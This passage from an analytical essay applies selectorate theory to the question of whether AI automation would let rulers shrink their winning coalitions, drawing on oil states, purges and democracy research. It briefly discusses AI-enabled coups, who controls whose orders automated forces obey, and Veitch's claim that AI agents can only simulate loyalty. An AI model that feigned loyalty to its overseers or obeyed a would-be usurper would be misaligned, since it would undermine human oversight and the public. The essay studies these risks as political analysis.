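Getting to that point could be dangerous for the ruler. If supporters expect to lose their places to AI no matter who is in charge, the loyalty norm stops working because they have no future rewards to protect. The leader must then match a challenger's offer in full, which would raise spending from 276 to the entire 1,000 with a coalition of 10. A ruler might therefore be least secure shortly before automation, when insiders can see it coming and can still stop it.

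A ruler who no longer needed workers would probably still depend on someone. Drago and Laine expect a few groups to control advanced AI: the companies that develop it, the states where they are based, and the firms that supply chips, robots and electricity. Being useful wouldn't be enough to put these groups in the winning coalition, just as it wasn't enough for Leopold's workers. They would belong to it only if they could withdraw their support and the ruler could neither force them to cooperate nor replace them in time.

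A chip manufacturer might have limited power over a ruler whose computers were already running, although the ruler would eventually need new chips. Engineers who could change whose orders the AI obeyed would have much more power. A ruler who replaced an army with AI might depend on a handful of developers instead of thousands of soldiers, and each developer could demand a very large reward.

Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. In selectorate terms, these measures would ensure that a ruler still needs the cooperation of some minimum number of people. Forethought also wants developers to build AI systems that follow the law. A system that refused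 illegal orders would constrain a ruler differently from a human supporter, because the ruler couldn't win it over with money or a government post.

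## Whether automation must shrink the winning coalition

In the calculations above, ordinary people lost most when the winning coalition shrank. The argument about AI therefore depends on whether rulers who no longer need workers would also need fewer supporters, and there are several reasons to think they might not.

### Voters without jobs

In a democracy, election rules determine how many supporters a leader needs, and a voter without a job counts as much as a voter with one. Pensioners pay little tax on work, yet governments that want their votes give them pensions and health care. Leopold's workers in the Congo were in the opposite position, because he needed their labour but not their consent. If automation put everyone out of work, a democratic leader would still have to win elections.

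Pensioners are an imperfect guide, because most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. A majority made up of workers therefore has its own reasons to pay for pensions. The same is partly true of other groups that modern states support although they produce little, such as disabled people, since anyone might become disabled. There is little experience of democracies in which most voters produce nothing the state can tax.

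A more serious difficulty is that the right to vote may depend on how much elites need ordinary people. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel argues that elites extended the vote because they needed large armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. For example, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Automation would weaken all three reasons.

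Von Knebel gives less weight to fear of revolt, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But he also cites research attributing reforms in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany to elites who wanted to prevent unrest, so his review doesn't settle how much that fear mattered.

The vote may survive today for different reasons than those that led elites to extend it. Von Knebel attributes the survival of democracies to stronger economies, greater success in war and better use of information, and expects AI to erode these advantages too. But these advantages mainly explain why democracies outperform dictatorships over decades, and a country could fall behind its rivals for a long time without abolishing elections.

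The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues more directly that the ability of courts, parties and civil society to restrain a government depends on how power is distributed in the country. A strike, for instance, works because lost labour is expensive. If a president ignored an election result and neither a general strike nor a mutiny could do much damage, it is unclear who would enforce the result.

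Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders always prefer a smaller coalition, so leaders would have a motive to try this. They point out that many elected leaders have turned their countries into dictatorships, so voting rules are not fixed. But leaders had this motive long before AI, and many democracies have survived it. For automation to shrink the coalition, it would have to make the attempt easier, and members of a large coalition would still oppose it. In the earlier example of a country of 10,000 people, members become better off as the coalition grows beyond 377, because the ruler has to spend more to keep them loyal.

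The owners of AI might also turn against elections. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that the rich tolerate democracy more easily when inequality is low or when they can move their capital abroad to escape high taxes. If AI concentrated wealth, voters would have more to gain from taxing it and owners would have more reason to resist. However, AI wealth might not be as immobile as oil. A company can't easily move a data centre, but it can move its profits and copies of its models.

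Elections could also survive when ordinary people have little power. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) models countries like this, where elites respect election results because competitive elections let them share power in a way they can all trust. This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that voting must disappear along with work. However, the elites in these countries don't grant the civil liberties and free press that would strengthen everyone else, so people could keep their votes and still lose most coordination goods.

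### Why supporters resist a purge

Dictators can't always shrink their coalitions, because the supporters they want to drop may join a rival first. In the 2008 model, the leader falls if even one coalition member backs the challenger, and anyone who expects to be dropped has a reason to do so.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that coalition members know they are among the leader's favourites but not how they rank. Each would gain from a purge that spared them, since fewer people would share the private goods. On average, though, they lose more from being dropped than they gain from staying.

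The earlier fixed-budget example can illustrate this. Suppose a ruler with a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000 wants to halve the coalition:

| | Private goods | Public goods | Satisfaction (√g + √z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member before the purge | 25 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Member who survives it | 50 | 0.13 | 7.4 |
| Member who is dropped | 0 | 0.13 | 0.4 |

A member with an even chance of staying in the coalition can expect a satisfaction of about 3.9, well below the present 5.5. Members would support the purge only if they were at least about 73 percent sure of staying, but only half can stay. This result depends on each extra unit of private goods being worth less than the one before. Members who valued every unit equally would be nearly indifferent to the purge, unless being dropped also meant prison or death.

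In this example, the ruler's total spending falls only from 277 to 264, because a challenger who needs just five supporters can offer each of them much more. When a coalition is already very small, the saving from shrinking it further may not justify the risk.

A ruler who shrinks the coalition has to act before the victims can organize. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 and summoned the country's leading officials six days later. He announced a plot against him, probably invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one by one. Guards led them out, and the regime later executed 22. Those who remained cheered once they realized they were safe. Hussein had the meeting filmed and distributed the video widely.

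If the ruler responds to the threat of revolt by cutting public goods, coalition members resist a purge less, because those who survive it gain more. People outside the coalition have no reason to object, because in this part of the model they receive the same public goods whatever the coalition's size. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect coalition members' resistance to weaken more when free resources are plentiful and the coalition is small. AI profits could therefore make coalition members more willing to accept a purge even before AI replaced anyone.

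Surviving insiders may have another reason to allow purges. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) changes the model so that members are as unsure of their future under the present ruler as under a rival. The ruler then has to match a rival's best offer in full. In the example above, each of the 10 members would receive about 91 units of private goods instead of 25. Because the ruler has to pay frightened supporters more, those who survive a purge may end up better paid.

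This effect fades as the coalition grows. Zeilberger also admits that one prediction, that such rulers will provide more public goods, seems to contradict the records of Joseph Stalin and Idi Amin.

### Insiders with power of their own

Selectorate theory treats supporters as largely interchangeable, and their only leverage over a leader is to join a rival. Some insiders have more power. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argued that institutions in some dictatorships let insiders hold leaders accountable for decisions about war. Civilian insiders tend to be more sceptical of using force than the officers who support a military junta. ISSF's *Roundtable 8-7*, a discussion of Weeks's later book, describes "machine" regimes, in which civilian dictators must answer to elites.

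A powerful elite can stop a ruler from shrinking the winning coalition while leaving everyone else worse off. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about a book on repression, Kaire (2026) explained that dictators with strong elites need those elites' support and sometimes keep it by attacking the opposition. For example, when economic reforms threatened party insiders' influence, Mexico's presidents compensated them by cracking down on opponents they had long tolerated.

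Kaire thinks AI might weaken such elites by creating rivals. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. If this produces a new elite whose success depends on Xi, he could rely less on established insiders, though Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this will go. Such a shift would change who belongs to the coalition without necessarily making it smaller, but the new members might find it harder to refuse him.

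The threat of defection and the power of institutions may not survive if AI can do the supporters' work. A general can threaten to defect because the ruler needs the general's troops. Once an automated force can replace those troops, the general's defection would change little, so the ruler no longer has to plan a surprise. Generals have strong reason to block such a force beforehand, but they may not recognize the danger if AI at first only helps their existing staff. Each may also wait for someone else to risk objecting.

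An institution's power depends on whose orders the automated forces follow. A party committee can vote to remove a leader, but somebody has to carry out the decision. If automated forces obeyed only the leader, the committee could not enforce its vote. If they obeyed whomever the committee appointed, automation could strengthen the committee, since no loyal general could keep a dismissed leader in office.

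### Oil states that look after their people

Even if the coalition did shrink, neglect might not follow, as it hasn't in some oil states. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents.

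In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Child and infant mortality may not be quite the same measure here, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The countries are also in different regions, but Oman did far better than the Middle Eastern average of 32, and Equatorial Guinea did worse than the sub-Saharan average of 89.

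Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. They expect oil states that face no serious threat to be run by small, corrupt coalitions that provide little welfare, much as selectorate theory predicts. Rulers become generous when an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because better public services rarely satisfy people who want their own state. Rivalries within the elite don't either, because the ruler can settle them with targeted payments.

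Oil money lets a ruler pay for both security and welfare, while a poor government facing the same movement may have to choose between them. In Eibl and Hertog's main statistical comparison, threatened oil states had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than unthreatened ones 15 years after the threat began. Inequality in health care and education also fell. The results for primary school enrolment were mixed.

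Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers choose welfare over political reform because welfare leaves them in control. This only appears to contradict the 2008 model, in which free resources lead threatened rulers to cut public goods. That model doesn't separate clinics from coordination goods such as a free press, so a ruler with a small coalition may provide good hospitals while banning opposition newspapers. Von Knebel thinks elites might offer Gulf-style services after automation, and suggests that such autocracies could be the most stable.

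Norway avoided the resource curse without a threat of revolt. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway already had a stable democracy, an effective bureaucracy and little corruption when it discovered oil. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic states avoided this. The finding agrees with the earlier regressions on large-coalition systems.

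Norway's experience with oil is good evidence against the claim that a windfall must shrink the coalition in a country that is already democratic. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the state still depends heavily on people who work. Norway's experience therefore can't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were worth taxing.

Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could follow either example. Few states are as democratic and well governed as Norway, and freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth consecutive year. As for Oman, they argue that a threatened ruler who builds a welfare state still has an incentive to neglect people, so the concession may not last.

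One reason to expect welfare to last, according to Eibl and Hertog, is that withdrawing it gives the opposition a cause to rally around. This protection would disappear if surveillance and automated weapons made opposition hopeless. The gains in Oman would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, because he would no longer have opposition to fear. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse, so even they don't claim that every country must succumb to it.

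### Critics of the argument about AI

Some critics reject the comparison with oil states. In a comment on Drago and Laine's essays, for instance, one reader disputes the standard account of the resource curse and says that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to be useful examples. Published research also gives reason to be cautious about the curse. Eibl and Hertog point out that most studies of oil and welfare control for income per person, which oil raises. These studies therefore compare oil states with countries that became rich in other ways, which makes the oil states look worse. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

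Other critics accept that rulers respond to incentives but doubt that automation would free them from needing support. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two dangers. One is the "despotic Leviathan" that Drago and Laine cite, a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control. The other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy to companies or other groups empowered by AI. The ruler of such a state might need support from more groups, though they would not necessarily represent ordinary people.

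The debate over automated armies is partly about how violent a ruler is willing to be. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another forum post, argues that states with robot soldiers may no longer need to be popular, because robots would carry out orders that people would refuse. One commenter replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the state was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. This constrains a ruler who wants a functioning country, but it offers people little protection against one who wants only the mine and does not need them.

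Another commenter questioned the post's history, arguing that pikemen and longbowmen had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracy didn't follow for centuries. If military technology affects the size of the coalition that loosely, automated weapons might not shrink it quickly. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. That would preserve the threat of revolt, but it would also give dangerous groups these weapons.

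Designers could try to build checks and balances into automated forces, for example by making a weapon accept an order only if officials answerable to the legislature or the courts also approved it. The ruler would then need those officials' cooperation, much as rulers now need generals. But anyone who controlled the software could remove the requirement, and a government buying an army might prefer one without it. Existing law offers little help, since the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to military, defence or national security uses (Veitch 2025, *Algorithmic A-Legality*).

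Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, nevertheless expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure. Dictatorships rely on punishment and loyalty, and he argues that neither works on machines. A government can't imprison an AI agent, and the agent can only simulate loyalty. Outsiders could also hack the systems the regime depends on, and automation would leave the government with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens.

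Part of this argument seems too strong. A ruler doesn't need a machine to feel loyal if it reliably follows orders, and can retrain or switch off one that doesn't. But a ruler who couldn't tell whether the machines would obey in a crisis would have good reason to keep people who could disable them. Those people could then bring down the regime, so the ruler would have to keep them loyal.
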